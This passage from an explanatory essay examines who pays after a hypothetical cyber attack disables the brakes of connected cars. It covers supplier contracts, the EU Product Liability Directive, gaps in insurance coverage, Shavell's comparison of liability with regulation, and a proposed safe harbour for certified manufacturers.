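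A manufacturer that has paid the victims can try to recover the money from the supplier, and the result depends mostly on their contract. If the telematics unit costs €60 and the contract limits the supplier's liability to the value of the 40,000 units sold, the supplier owes at most €2.4 million of a €17 million loss, and the manufacturer bears the other €14.6 million. The limit doesn't bind the victims, who could sue the supplier for the full amount. The supplier would then have to recover the excess from the manufacturer.

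Under the Directive, a component supplier isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product or to the manufacturer's instructions. The supplier would argue that it never chose to connect the unit to the brakes, while the manufacturer would argue that it had asked for a unit that rejects forged commands. A court could reasonably blame both, so the contract should record who was responsible for the barrier between the unit and the brakes.

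Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their contracts who provides security updates and who must hand over the information needed to defend a claim. If a supplier withholds its source code, the manufacturer may be unable to comply with a court's disclosure order, and the court may then presume a defect.

The Directive also lets very small software companies negotiate an exemption from these recovery claims. This helps start-ups sell to large manufacturers, but it leaves the manufacturer as the only company with a financial reason to check the start-ups' work.

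### Insurance that stops at cyber attacks

The manufacturer probably has insurance, but even product liability and cyber policies together may not cover the three deaths. Product liability policies pay for injuries, but some exclude harm from cyber attacks. A clause that the London insurance market introduced in 2003 excludes loss from the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm", which describes the brake attack. Cyber policies cover costs such as restoring systems and notifying customers, but typically exclude bodily injury.

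Since 2020, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has phased in a requirement that policies make clear whether they cover cyber losses. A manufacturer can then at least discover a gap in its coverage before an attack.

Insurance may not cover attacks by foreign states. In 2023 an appeals court in New Jersey held that a traditional war exclusion didn't excuse insurers from paying the drug company Merck for damage from NotPetya, malware that the US government attributed to Russia. By then Lloyd's had told its insurers to exclude from standalone cyber policies any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a country's ability to function. Disabling every connected car in a country might meet that test, while disabling 500 wouldn't, so cover is most likely to fail in the largest attacks.

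### When the threat of paying works

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). In favour of liability, he argued that companies usually know more than regulators about the risks of their own products, and that courts incur costs only when harm happens. But liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if it expects to escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims can't trace the harm or each has lost too little to sue.

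The cause in the example is fairly easy to trace because 500 simultaneous brake failures attract investigators. Tracing the cause would be much harder for one car's brake failure, a stolen location record, or a flaw that an attacker used three years earlier.

Whether a liable company can pay depends on the size of the attack. A large manufacturer can pay €17 million. If the attacker had reached all 40,000 cars with the same results, the claims would be 80 times as large, about €1.4 billion. An established carmaker might survive that, but a company the size of Fisker could not, and the supplier probably couldn't either. The Directive lets countries compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. Victims can also be unable to recover from a solvent company if the court has no jurisdiction over it. Law360 reports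 that the Korean parent companies of Hyundai and Kia left the American litigation in 2024 for this reason.

People will sue over deaths and serious injuries, but almost nobody will sue over a €500 fall in resale value or an hour in a traffic jam. Insurers and cities can combine small losses, as they did against Hyundai and Kia. Still, if an attacker stopped every car in a city without injuring anyone, the companies would pay almost nothing for the disruption.

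Liability is a reasonable deterrent against flaws that cause visible crashes in modest numbers, but a weak one against privacy harms, city-wide disruption and attacks on a whole fleet. Prior approval and update duties matter most for those harms. Liability can influence decisions such as the manufacturer's slow release of the fix. No regulator could have known whether six weeks or ten days was feasible, but the manufacturer did, and the prospect of paying for accidents in the meantime gave it a reason to hurry.

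### A safe harbour for certified manufacturers

Manufacturers could reasonably ask for a safe harbour in return for meeting demanding rules. A safe harbour limits the liability of a company that has met a set standard. Ohio has had one for ordinary data breaches since 2018. It gives a company a defence against negligence claims over a breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework.

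The case for extending the safe harbour to cars is stronger than critics sometimes allow. No car is perfectly secure, and a jury that has heard how people died may treat any flaw as negligence. Companies that don't know how much security a court will consider enough may spend money on legal documents instead of testing. A safe harbour would also give American manufacturers a reason to obtain a certificate that no federal law requires.

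But a full safe harbour would work badly for vehicles. The manufacturer in the example could have held certificates under both ISO/SAE 21434 and UN R155 and still left the brakes exposed. The victims and their insurers would then bear the €17 million instead of the companies. A safe harbour would also give companies more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Shavell argued that compliance with regulation shouldn't automatically excuse a company, because companies that could cheaply do more than the minimum would do only the minimum.

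EU countries couldn't adopt a full safe harbour for these claims, since the Directive forbids national law to limit liability towards injured people. American states could, and a narrower version would be worth trying there. Victims would still receive full compensation, but the manufacturer would not face punitive damages, the extra sums that juries can award to punish a company. To qualify, it would have to withstand attacks by independent testers on any system that can reach the brakes or steering, and install each urgent fix on a set share of its cars within 30 days. The manufacturer in the example still had 200 owners waiting for an offer, so it might well have missed that target.
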